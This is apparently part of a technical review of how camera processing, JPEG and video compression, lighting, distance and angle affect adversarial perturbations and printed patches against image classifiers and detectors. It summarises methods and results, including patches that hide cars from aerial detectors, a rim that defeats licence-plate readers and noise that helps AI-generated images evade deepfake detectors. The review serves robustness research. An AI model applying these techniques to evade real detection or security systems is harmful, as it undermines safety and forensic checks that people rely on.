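Demosaicing and denoising weaken fine, faint patterns not designed to survive them, but sharpening and local tone mapping can strengthen whatever is left. The ISP therefore does not reliably preserve adversarial patterns or defend against them. According to Phan and colleagues, researchers assumed in most attack papers that the ISP preserves these patterns, while others proposed parts of it as defences.

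The results of *All You Need is RAW* offer limited support for the idea of natural protection, because the attacks changed image files by only a few levels per pixel and did not account for the processing that followed. By contrast, every photograph of a printed pattern has already gone through an ISP. The printed turtle of Athalye and colleagues misled its classifier in most photographs, although they had not simulated demosaicing, denoising or tone mapping, so an ordinary ISP evidently isn't enough to stop a bold pattern.

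An attacker can also use the ISP. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) alters RAW data so that the picture changes its appearance when software shrinks it to the model's input size. The attack computes gradients through the ISP if the ISP is differentiable, and through a proxy network if it isn't. It isn't a physical attack because it requires access to the RAW data, but it shows that an ISP between the attacker and the model does not by itself prevent an attack.

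To mislead deepfake detectors, *ISPCloak* converts AI-generated images to RAW with an invertible network, adds simulated sensor noise and converts them back. Against a detector called SAFE, the success rate, meaning the share of AI-generated images that evaded detection, was as follows:

| Added noise | Without ISP | With ISP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.37% | 39.27% |
| Poisson and Gaussian | 62.73% | 81.54% |

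The ISP made almost no difference by itself but added 19 points when combined with noise. The paper attributes this to the ISP giving the noise the structure of real camera noise. However, the version with the ISP also changed the images almost three times as much in $L_2$ distance, which may account for part of the gain. Gaussian noise of constant strength reached 80.61% with the ISP, while noise that grew with brightness reached only 46.29%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that detectors respond to the way real noise increases with light.

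## JPEG and video compression

Most cameras compress the finished colour picture before saving or sending it, usually as a JPEG file. JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, and small-norm perturbations consist largely of such detail.

### How JPEG changes a picture

Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, sets out the steps. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels:

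$$\begin{aligned}Y&=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B\\ C_b&=128-0.169R-0.331G+0.5B\\ C_r&=128+0.5R-0.419G-0.081B\end{aligned}$$

The encoder then usually halves the width and height of the colour channels, a step called chroma subsampling, because people see colour less sharply than brightness. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers blue by 10 in neighbouring pixels. The $C_b$ values change by +5 and −5, which average to zero when the encoder shrinks the channel. Only changes of about 1 level in $Y$ remain.

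Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. This converts the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern in the block. One coefficient represents the block's average value, and the others represent patterns ranging from a gradual fade across the block to a one-pixel chequerboard.

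The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $T_q$ and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by the same step size, so the coefficient returns as

$$\hat c = T_q\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{T_q}\right)$$

The step sizes come from a standard table $T$, which the quality factor $q$ scales:

$$T_q=\left\lfloor\frac{s\,T+50}{100}\right\rfloor,\qquad s=\begin{cases}5000/q & q<50\\ 200-2q & q\ge 50\end{cases}$$

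JPEG keeps every step size between 1 and 255. A last stage packs the rounded numbers without further loss.

### A worked example

The standard brightness table has a step of 11 for the slowest horizontal fade and 99 for the chequerboard. At quality 50, $s$ is 100, which leaves these steps unchanged. Suppose a perturbation raises both coefficients from zero, their value on a plain grey wall, to 38. For the fade, this means making the left half of the block about 5 levels brighter and the right half about 5 levels darker. For the chequerboard, it means raising and lowering alternate pixels by about 6 levels.

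| Pattern | Quality | Step | 38 ÷ step | Rounded | Returns as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fade | 50 | 11 | 3.45 | 3 | 33 |
| Slow fade | 92 | 2 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Chequerboard | 50 | 99 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Chequerboard | 92 | 16 | 2.38 | 2 | 32 |

Texture in the scene can cause JPEG to enlarge a perturbation. If the chequerboard coefficient is already 30, it rounds to 0 at quality 50. A perturbation that adds 38 raises it to 68, which rounds to 99, so JPEG enlarges the change from 38 to 99. If all starting values were equally likely, rounding would leave the change intact on average. In real pictures, however, most high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so rounding usually removes small changes to them.

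A typical small-norm perturbation spreads its effect over all 64 coefficients. If it raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel at random by $\epsilon$ levels, each coefficient changes by a random amount with standard deviation $\epsilon$. On a plain wall, the following shares of changes don't round to zero:

| Change per pixel | Slow fade, quality 50 | Chequerboard, quality 50 | Slow fade, quality 92 | Chequerboard, quality 92 |
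|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 73% | 0.2% | 95% | 62% |
| 4 levels | 17% | 0% | 80% | 5% |

Either setting does little damage to a high-contrast patch. For example, a chequerboard that goes 100 levels above and below grey has a coefficient of about 657, which becomes 693 after compression at quality 50.

Image size also matters because the camera compresses the photograph before software shrinks it for the model. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, each 8×8 block becomes less than half a pixel wide in the model's input. Only the block's average still affects the input, and at quality 50 rounding changes that average by at most one brightness level. Digital experiments usually compress images already at the model's input size, so they overstate how much JPEG damages a large pattern in a high-resolution photograph. They are more accurate when the software crops the photograph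 to a distant sign and barely shrinks the result.

An attacker also can't control where the JPEG block grid falls on a printed pattern, so simulations of JPEG for physical attacks should shift the grid at random, as with the colour mosaic.

### Gradients through rounding

Everything in JPEG except rounding and clipping has a simple derivative. Let $x=c/T_q$ be a coefficient after division and $r=x-\mathrm{round}(x)$ the part that rounding removes. The most common replacements are:

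| Method | Output in the forward pass | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Identity gradient (straight-through estimator) | $\mathrm{round}(x)$ | $1$ |
| Cubic, by Shin and Song | $\mathrm{round}(x)+r^3$ | $3r^2$ |
| Fourier series | $x-\frac1\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(-1)^{k+1}}{k}\sin(2\pi kx)$ | $1-2\sum_{k=1}^{K}(-1)^{k+1}\cos(2\pi kx)$ |

The cubic is never off by more than 0.125 of a step, and its slope is larger for coefficients that are closer to surviving rounding. Suppose a perturbation has raised both coefficients of the worked example to 4, where both still round to zero at quality 50. The cubic's slope is 0.40 for the fade, which is close to surviving, and only 0.005 for the chequerboard, so the optimiser favours the fade. The identity has a slope of 1 for both, so the optimiser may keep using its allowance on a chequerboard that JPEG will erase. However, the cubic's slope is zero when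 $x$ is exactly a whole number, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow when it starts from a perfectly plain block.

*Invertible Image Signal Processing* approximates JPEG's rounding function with a Fourier series. Adding terms makes the curve follow the rounding function more closely, but it also takes longer to compute and makes the curve ripple. With ten terms and a quantisation step of 99, the slope is +2.8 at a coefficient of 38 and −4.5 at 43, although real JPEG rounds both to zero. An optimiser that follows this slope will often change the coefficient in the wrong direction.

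*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) replaces rounding with a random choice among the allowed values, and uses this to derive a soft version of rounding that is differentiable everywhere. Each frequency has its own adjustable parameter.

A JPEG simulator's quality setting may not match a real encoder's. At quality 50, the simulated JPEG in *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) has about the same PSNR as the standard encoder at about quality 80. An attacker who relied on the simulator's setting would prepare for much weaker compression than intended.

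### How well the simulators work

Reich compared several simulators with the JPEG encoder in OpenCV, a standard software library. He used PSNR on 14 images to measure how closely the simulated pictures matched the encoder's output. To test how useful the gradients were, he attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 5,000 ImageNet images in ten steps, changing each pixel by at most 3 levels. He gave the attack the quality factor and compressed the results with real JPEG before classifying them, so lower accuracy means a better attack.

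| Simulator | PSNR (dB), qualities 1–99 | PSNR (dB), qualities 1–10 | Accuracy, qualities 1–99 | Accuracy, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 66.83% | 33.36% |
| Fourier, from *Invertible Image Signal Processing* | 38.10 | 29.45 | 43.44% | 24.42% |
| Exact rounding with the slope of a tanh curve | 40.02 | 31.63 | 25.30% | 14.72% |
| Shin and Song's cubic | 38.71 | 31.07 | 15.11% | 8.98% |
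| Reich, smooth version | 42.60 | 38.28 | 14.39% | 7.97% |
| Reich, exact forward pass | 43.49 | 41.14 | 15.02% | 8.35% |

Reich kept the cubic approximation and added details that earlier simulators had left out. At quality 1, for example, the formula scales a quantization step of 99 to 4,950, but real JPEG caps steps at 255. Adding this cap to Shin and Song's simulator raised PSNR at qualities 1 to 10 from 31.07 to 35.10 dB and made almost no difference at higher qualities. Clipping the output image's pixel values to the valid range helped at all qualities.

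*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, reports improvements of 3.47 dB on average and 9.51 dB under strong compression, which match the gap between the exact forward pass and the tanh method. For attacks, the average gain over Shin and Song's much older simulator is less than one percentage point.

A realistic picture thus does not guarantee a useful gradient. Reich showed this most clearly by changing only the rounding function in his simulator. With the Fourier series, PSNR was 41.28 dB, not far below the cubic's 42.60 dB, but the attack lowered accuracy only to 39.53%, compared with 14.39% for the cubic. With a sigmoid, it lowered accuracy to 20.28%. At qualities 1 to 10, the sigmoid produced a stronger attack than the cubic, leaving accuracy at 6.34% rather than 7.97%.

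Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, also found that the cubic had lower error than the Fourier series at every quality factor they tried on 1,000 images.

The identity gradient produced a weaker attack than the cubic's slope when both used the exact forward pass. Reich reports accuracies of 25.30% with the identity gradient and 7.22% with the cubic's slope, both at a limit of 3 levels. But Reich also reports 7.22% for the cubic's slope at a limit of 9 levels and 15.02% at 3, so the fair comparison is probably 25.30% with 15.02%. The identity gradient is weaker either way, but it is the easiest method to program and still produces a strong attack.

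### JPEG as a defence

Dziugaite and colleagues (2016) found that JPEG compression often restored the correct label when a perturbation was small, but was not enough against larger ones. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested several image transformations as defences, including JPEG. JPEG was attractive as a defence because it takes little computation and needs no change to the model.

Shin and Song replied that an attacker can put a differentiable version of JPEG in front of the model and optimise the image through both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the JPEG defence of Guo, Rana and colleagues just by treating JPEG as the identity function when computing gradients. The BPDA attack in *All You Need is RAW* also overcame JPEG almost completely.

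Stronger compression doesn't make JPEG an effective defence. In Reich's results, JPEG qualities of 1 to 10 cut accuracy to 33.36% without any attack, and the attack reduced it further to 7.97%. JPEG seriously hinders only attackers who ignore it or guess its settings wrongly.

### Compression by social networks

Social networks compress uploaded pictures and don't publish their settings. Liu and colleagues uploaded adversarial images to Facebook, downloaded them again and inferred the quality settings from the step sizes in the files. Facebook had used quality 92 for most of them, although it chooses the value separately for each picture. The same method gave 58 for WeChat and 85 for QQ, two Chinese services.

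Facebook also applies an enhancement filter and shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels. Liu and colleagues imitated everything except JPEG with a neural network, which they trained on 3,000 pairs of images from before and after upload. A cubic JPEG simulator at quality 92 followed the network. Their attack aims to mislead the classifier both with and without the upload:

$$\max_{x'}\ \lambda\,\mathcal L\big(f(x'),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L\big(f(G(x')),y\big)$$

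Here $x'$ is the altered image, $y$ the true label, $\mathcal L$ the classification loss and $G$ the simulated network. A small $\lambda$ puts most weight on the uploaded version.

In the following results, the PGD attack on a ResNet-50 classifier could change each pixel by at most 1 level. Attack success rate is the share of 200 test images that the classifier mislabelled.

| Simulated during optimisation | Before upload | After Facebook |
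|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| JPEG only, by Shin and Song's method | 58.0% | 81.5% |
| Neural network only | 89.0% | 56.0% |
| Neural network that predicts only the changes | 91.5% | 60.5% |
| The same network followed by JPEG | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Adding JPEG raised success after upload by 28 points. A general-purpose network evidently did not learn block-wise rounding well from 3,000 examples, while a simulator built from the known formula worked well and needed no training. However, the JPEG-only attack was weak before upload, probably because its objective covered only the compressed image.

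After upload, success rates fell most for attacks that stop close to the decision boundary. C&W's rate, for example, fell from 100% to 19.0%. With the full simulator, it was still 70.5% after upload at a similar perturbation size.

### The wrong quality factor

Liu and colleagues also sent images designed for Facebook through the other two services. These results are for a VGG-19 classifier:

| Attack | Before upload | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
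|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 98.0% | 45.0% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| PGD designed for Facebook | 99.0% | 93.0% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary C&W | 100% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| C&W designed for Facebook | 100% | 70.0% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

The PGD version lost nearly all its advantage on the other services, possibly because of their larger quantisation steps. The chequerboard step is 16 at quality 92, 30 at quality 85 and 83 at quality 58, so a coefficient change of 10 on a plain surface survives at quality 92 but rounds to zero at the other two settings. The services may also differ in their filters, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the quality factor.

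Repeated compression causes a similar mismatch. A second pass with the same table and block grid changes almost nothing, because the coefficients are already multiples of the step sizes, but a different table can remove a coefficient that the first pass preserved. For example, compression at quality 50 alone would change a chequerboard coefficient of 55 to 99. If quality 92 comes first, the coefficient becomes 48, which quality 50 then rounds to zero.

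Liu and colleagues tested their version of PGD against ResNet-50 on images that Facebook had compressed. Compressing the images again with JPEG at quality 75 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.5% to 39.5%, and that of ordinary PGD from 43.5% to 19.5%. They had not optimised their attack for the second compression, so an attacker who expected it could probably do better. The success rates also include any mistakes that compression would have caused without a perturbation.

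### Training over a range of qualities

An attacker who doesn't know the quality factor can draw it at random during EOT. *StegaStamp* (2019), a method for hiding messages in images that people print and photograph, draws it uniformly from 50 to 100. To approximate rounding, *StegaStamp* uses a simplified cubic that applies only to coefficients smaller than half a quantization step and leaves larger ones unrounded. Its simulated JPEG therefore removes weak detail without distorting strong detail.

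*Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, by Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, instead searches for a JPEG quality setting that adapts the attack to the target, rather than averaging gradients over several settings.

Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) combine a range of JPEG qualities with the identity gradient in *MetaCloak-JPEG*. Their perturbation is meant to protect face photographs by preventing anyone who trains an image generator on the altered pictures from getting convincing fakes. The optimisation starts at quality 95 and gradually widens the range, reaching 50 at the halfway point, because they argue that strong compression at the outset makes the gradient too noisy. Most of the randomly drawn transformations include JPEG, and some add blurring, flipping or cropping before or after it.

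They report that 91.3% of the perturbation survives JPEG compression, compared with about 35% at the start. They calculate this by multiplying the cosine of the angle between the perturbation before and after compression by the share of its length that remains (capped at 1), then taking the square root. The square root raises the final figure, which would otherwise be only about 83%. The measure also covers only the perturbation's shape and size, not its effect on a model.

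*MetaCloak-JPEG* measured protection by how badly an image generator reconstructed the altered pictures, with a higher loss meaning better protection. Its method scored higher than an earlier one, PhotoGuard, at all nine JPEG quality settings tested from 50 to 100, by 0.125 on average. But the test used only four pictures, and the loss for unaltered pictures varied between 0.12 and 0.24 with no clear trend. PhotoGuard scored below the unaltered pictures at five of the nine settings. This much noise makes the average lead uncertain.

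The largest gain reported in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, 0.212, was at quality 100, although Fardin and colleagues say the largest gains came under strong compression. They also believe theirs is the first work to make perturbations survive JPEG by sending gradients through it, but Shin and Song had done this years earlier. They didn't run the optimisation without the identity gradient or without the gradual schedule, so the result can't be attributed to either. Covering a range of qualities is sensible, but the paper is only weak evidence for it.

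### Photographed patches

The attack results of Reich, Liu and colleagues, and Fardin and colleagues all concern small-norm perturbations in image files, with limits of 1 to 9 levels per pixel. They show that JPEG can erase such perturbations, but that many survive if the attack models JPEG. They provide little evidence of how JPEG affects a printed patch, whose colours may differ by 100 levels or more and whose finest detail the lens and demosaicing have already removed.

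The limited evidence from photographs suggests that ordinary JPEG compression is a minor problem for bold patterns. Athalye and colleagues designed their adversarial turtle without simulating compression, and it still worked. If their camera saved JPEG files, as most do by default, the pattern survived JPEG compression. Kurakin and colleagues measured JPEG's destruction rate, but only on digital images. Researchers have also tested the Camera-Agnostic Patch under JPEG.

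A researcher could easily test JPEG's effect directly by photographing a patch once in RAW, developing the file with fixed settings and saving it at several quality factors. Any difference in the attack's success would then come from JPEG alone. Repeating this at several distances would show the distance at which the pattern becomes small enough for the 8×8 blocks to affect it.

### Video and learned codecs

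Driver-assistance and security systems often work with video. Like JPEG, the common video standards H.264 and H.265 transform blocks and round the coefficients, but they first predict each block from its neighbours or from other frames, and encode only the difference. A printed pattern that stays still may look sharp after a few frames because the encoder can copy it from earlier ones. When the pattern moves or turns, the prediction gets worse and the encoder has to round more of the pattern again.

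With bitrate control, how much detail an adversarial pattern keeps depends partly on the rest of the scene. An encoder with a fixed data limit rounds more coarsely when the picture is busy, so a poster can lose detail when traffic passes. Choosing a random JPEG quality for each frame doesn't reproduce this effect, because errors in real video carry over from one frame to the next.

Jia and colleagues filmed their signs with phones in driving tests, and all four attacks still succeeded in most frames. Phones normally record in H.264 or H.265, so this is indirect evidence that strong patterns can survive video compression. They did not vary the bitrate or compare the video with uncompressed frames, so how much compression weakened the attacks is unknown. The JPEG experiments don't measure this either, because they used separate still images. Open questions are how much a low bitrate weakens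 a moving patch and whether simulating the encoder during optimisation would help.

Reich cites work on unattacked video in which training on H.264 footage made a segmentation model only slightly more robust to compression. A vision system may therefore make more mistakes at low bitrates with or without a patch.

Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with neural networks. According to Reich, no widely supported standard for them has emerged, which limits their use. Liu and colleagues tested one learned compressor, ComDefend, as a defence on images that had already passed through Facebook. It reduced the success rate of their PGD attack from 88.5% to 36.0%, a slightly larger reduction than JPEG at quality 75 achieved. They had not optimised the attack through ComDefend, so this result has the same weakness as the early results for JPEG.

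## Which capture effects destroy perturbations most often

Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroy small-norm perturbations far more often than changes in brightness or contrast do. Printed patches, by contrast, fail mainly when they are small in the picture, photographed at a steep angle, or washed out or recoloured by the light. The evidence on small-norm perturbations comes mostly from simulations and the evidence on patches from small experiments with real cameras, so the two are hard to compare directly.

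### The 2016 printing experiment

Kurakin and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 classifier with three methods. The one-step method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method changes pixels by one brightness level per step, recalculates the gradient after each step and keeps the total change to each pixel within $\epsilon$. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps but targets the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. With $\epsilon=16$, both iterative methods take 20 steps.

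The researchers printed pairs of clean and altered images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. Codes in the corners let software straighten each photograph and crop out the images. They held the phone roughly straight on in normal indoor light, and otherwise deliberately did not control the angle, distance or lighting. None of the three methods took the printer or the camera into account.

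The researchers then calculated the destruction rate, treating printing, photographing and cropping together as one transformation. Each experiment used 102 images. One set was random, and the other contained only images for which the digital attack had worked with at least 80% confidence.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | One-step, random | One-step, selected | Basic iterative, random | Basic iterative, selected | Least-likely, random | Least-likely, selected |
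|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy most on digital images reduced it least on photographs of the printed images. On random images with $\epsilon=16$, accuracy under the least-likely-class method was 1.0% digitally and 60.0% in the photographs. Under the one-step method, it was 36.3% digitally and 36.4% in the photographs.

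Photographing also caused errors on clean images, which the destruction rate does not account for. Among the selected images in the one-step experiment, the classifier recognised 81.8% of the clean photographs and 5.1% of the altered ones, so the perturbation still reduced accuracy by about 77 percentage points. For the least-likely-class method, the figures were 95.8% and 87.5%, a reduction of only 8 points. At $\epsilon=2$, the least-likely-class perturbation no longer had a measurable effect.

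To find out which effects destroyed the perturbations, the researchers applied each one separately and digitally to 1,000 images with $\epsilon=16$. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative perturbations, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative methods, but no effect destroyed every perturbation.

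The rates come from ten-year-old attacks that were not designed to survive a camera. Designing a perturbation to withstand image processing can change the result a great deal, as Liu and colleagues showed by simulating a social network's compression during optimisation.

### Why many small steps survived less well

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which depend on a precise combination of pixel values that a photograph disturbs.

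The difference is partly due to the size of the perturbations. The one-step method moves every pixel by the full 16 levels, unless the pixel reaches black or white. In the iterative methods, the gradient for a pixel can change sign between steps. If 12 of the 20 steps raise a pixel and 8 lower it, the pixel ends up only 4 levels from its original value. The iterative perturbation can therefore be weaker overall, and blur or rounding removes it more easily.

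The iterative methods also adapt to one exact image. The one-step method uses a single gradient, so it can exploit only a broad trend in how the classifier responds. Later steps of an iterative method exploit how the classifier responds to one particular combination of pixel values. The altered image can end up in a small region where the classifier is confidently wrong. A slight change in any of many directions then moves the image out of that region. This would explain why selecting confident errors raised the destruction rate for the iterative methods and lowered it for the one-step method. It would also explain why noise destroyed so many perturbations, although a linear model predicts that noise will rarely cancel one.

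The gap between the basic iterative and one-step methods was larger with more steps, which fits this account. Among the selected images, it was 31 points with two or three steps ($\epsilon=2$) and 55 points with 20 steps ($\epsilon=16$). However, the size limit $\epsilon$ also increased, so the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the number of steps.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) takes thousands of small optimization steps, so taking many steps is not harmful in itself. However, they do little to improve a perturbation that works for only one version of the image.

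### Newer digital tests

The results of two 2026 studies only partly match the older ranking. *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face-recognition networks, uses changes in facial appearance as triggers. It still worked under mild blur and the tested levels of Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), but stronger blur and JPEG compression substantially reduced its success. Noise was less harmful than in the 2016 tests, possibly because a trigger made of facial features doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

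*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested perturbations with limits of 2 to 8 against detectors of AI-generated images. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance because it weakened the perturbation. Stronger compression reduced performance again because it harmed the detectors even on unattacked images. Ranking capture effects therefore requires subtracting the errors each effect causes by itself.

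### A car detector seen from above

The patch that works best digitally may not work best in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches that hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector. The ON patch lies on the car's roof, and the OFF patch is three long strips on the ground around the car.

The later paper's digital tests are new, but its physical results restate those of *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which it cites. The physical evidence is therefore five years old, and the two papers are not independent evidence on this point.

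In the digital tests, the OFF patch lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the ON patch. For the physical tests, Du and colleagues filmed cars from a tenth-floor window and divided the average confidence with the patch by the average without it, so lower means a stronger attack. For static cars in sunlight, the results were:

| Car | ON patch | OFF patch |
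|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.748 |

Woo and Lee suggest that the OFF patch depends on its exact position relative to the car and its surroundings, which is easy to control digitally but not on a street. The ON patch stays on the car and remains visible. Loss of fine detail is a less likely explanation, because the ON design had smaller printed cells than the OFF design, about 6 mm wide compared with about 8 mm.

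The digital ranking also depends on the measure. The ON patch was slightly stronger than the OFF patch even digitally when measured by average precision (5.98% against 7.46%, where lower means a stronger attack).

The same problem affects the finding that simulated weather in training didn't help. Adding snow, rain, fog and other effects to the optimisation reduced the fall in confidence from 72.6% to 53.8% for the ON patch and from 85.5% to 79.4% for the OFF patch. But it also lowered average precision, from 5.98% to 4.10% for ON and from 7.46% to 4.93% for OFF, which suggests a stronger attack. This pattern held when the test images contained simulated weather too. Du and colleagues had also found that weather training weakened the effect on confidence, so they printed only patches trained without it. The value of weather training for real photographs therefore remains unknown.

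A second reversal in their results may be due to distance or the scene. In the digital tests, the ON patch reduced confidence more in a car park (88%) than on the side street (71%). In the physical tests in sunlight, it was much weaker in the car park, with ratios of 0.509 for the grey car and 0.746 for the white one. The car park images came from a drone at 60 metres and the side street images from a window at 40 metres. The extra distance may not be the cause, because the two scenes also had different backgrounds and separately optimised patches.

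The patch on the grey car on the side street worked about equally well in sun (0.251) and shade (0.255), while the patch on the white car worked better in shade (0.197) than in sun (0.285).

### A printed rim around a licence plate

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) printed a pattern that surrounds a licence plate without covering it. They designed one version to make an open-source plate reader fail and the other to make it report a chosen false number. They photographed the plate in four kinds of light from a grid of positions up to 50 feet (15 metres) away, and also from a drone in sunlight.

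Kalidasu and Ganapathy's disruptive rim reduced correct readings of licence plates by 72.5% when they inserted it digitally and by 49.2% in real photographs. Lighting accounted for part of the gap. The physical reduction was 60.0% in full sun, but at night with a camera flash the rim increased correct readings by 35%. Licence plates reflect a flash straight back at the camera, so the plate was bright and easy to read while the paper rim stayed dark. They had also designed the rim to enlarge the area that the detector marks as a plate, and they think this helped the detector find the plate, which it often missed without the rim.

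Distance strongly affected the reader even without the rim, and adding the rim did not increase this effect. Counting reading failures at long range would therefore have overstated the attack's effect, because the reader makes some of those errors anyway.

The researchers also removed two parts of the optimisation, one at a time, and tested the results digitally. One warps the rim to match the viewing angle in each training image, and the other, a total variation penalty, discourages colour differences between neighbouring pixels.

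| Removed from the optimisation | Change in correct readings | Change in successful false numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective warping | +107% | −70.4% |
| Smoothness penalty | +98.7% | Almost none left |

The smoothness penalty's effect is consistent with the loss of fine detail, since even a digital test must resample the rim to fit each view. But the researchers think the penalty helps mainly by reducing overfitting, because they had only 240 training images. They didn't photograph the weaker versions, so the test can't show whether the penalty also helps against blur or demosaicing.

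Woo and Lee obtained a similar result with their OFF patch. It lowered the detector's confidence by 33% without a smoothness penalty, by 81% with a moderate penalty, and by 47% with a very strong one. The strongest penalty made the patch almost uniform in colour, so a patch needs some contrast between its parts as well as large shapes.

### One fixed patch from many views

*AdvScene* examines where a finished patch works once it is attached to an object. The method builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, inserts the patch and renders the scene from new viewpoints.

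To check the renderings, the researchers attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier returned the chosen label.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Rendered scene | Flat patch pasted into the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
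| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

Success in nearly frontal photographs fell from about 61% to 25% beyond 3 metres. A steep angle destroyed the attack at close range but not at 1 to 3 metres, where it succeeded more often than from the front. This is hard to explain by geometry alone, but the mix of objects photographed may have differed between groups.

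The paper reports 99.3% agreement between the renderings and the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall success rates (46.0% and 45.3%), so errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the small number of pixels on the object and to errors in the reconstruction. Blur and processing in the real camera could also have contributed.

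They then used the renderings to compare ways of training the patch. Without EOT, the patch hardly worked except near its original viewpoint. Training with random geometric changes, such as rotation, perspective and scale, gave nearly the full benefit of EOT across viewing angles. Training only with blur, noise and JPEG, or only with reduced resolution and rounding, left the success rate close to zero.

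Camera effects may still matter, because the test varied the viewpoint, distance and zoom but not the lighting, motion blur or sensor processing. A patch trained to withstand blur therefore had little chance to benefit from that training. The result does show that resistance to camera effects is no substitute for resistance to changes in viewpoint. Adding the camera effects to the geometric ones also helped somewhat across distances, where loss of resolution matters most.

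The smoothness penalty made only a modest difference here, possibly because the standard training already included random blur and reduced resolution, which also discourage fine detail.

### Light and colour

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested lighting most directly in *Breaking the Illusion*. They placed a printed patch among household objects, fixed the camera's exposure time and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. Once the picture was bright enough to clip, the detector performed as well as it did with no patch. Darker scenes had little effect on the patch. The digital version of the patch worked equally well across the whole range, so a brightness test on finished images would have missed the failure. In practice, automatic exposure would prevent some of this clipping.

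They also lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small network to find the closest digital imitation. In one example, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 under the imitation, so the simulation greatly overstated the attack's effect even with the best-matching colour settings.

### Comparing the effects

The measurements use different definitions of success, so the sizes of the losses are comparable only within a row.

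| Effect | Perturbation | Measured loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, photographing and cropping | Small-norm, one step, 16 levels | 12.5% destroyed | Moderate: real photographs, but one printer and phone (Kurakin and colleagues) |
| Printing, photographing and cropping | Small-norm, least-likely class, 16 levels | 72.2% destroyed | Moderate, for the same reasons |
| Brightness and contrast | Small-norm, 16 levels | Under 5% destroyed; under 20% for least-likely class | Weak for real cameras: digital only |
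| Blur, noise and JPEG, one at a time | Small-norm, iterative, 16 levels | Up to 80–90% destroyed | Weak for real cameras: digital only |
| Distance over 3 m | Patch | Success falls from 61% to 25% | Moderate: real photographs, but size and blur change together (*AdvScene*) |
| Angle over 45°, under 1 m | Patch | Success falls from 63% to 0.2% | Weak: no such fall at 1–3 m (*AdvScene*) |
| Overexposure | Patch | All effect lost | Moderate: real photographs, but one indoor scene (*Breaking the Illusion*) |
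| Flash at night | Rim around a reflective plate | Attack reversed: 35% more correct readings | Moderate, but specific to reflective surfaces (Kalidasu and Ganapathy) |
| Sun instead of shade | Patch on a car roof | Confidence ratio rises from 0.197 to 0.285 on one car, no change on another | Weak: two cars (Du and colleagues) |

The hypothesis that cameras remove fine detail first would explain most of the table. Small-norm perturbations consist largely of fine, faint detail, so blur, resampling and compression should damage them most. A patch has large, high-contrast shapes that survive these effects, so it should fail only when it covers too few pixels or when light and colour change its shapes.

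The 2016 results support the first part, since brightness changes preserve fine detail and did little damage. The overexposure test supports the second part. So do the road tests of Jia and colleagues and the Full Distance Attack, in which patches usually weakened at long range.

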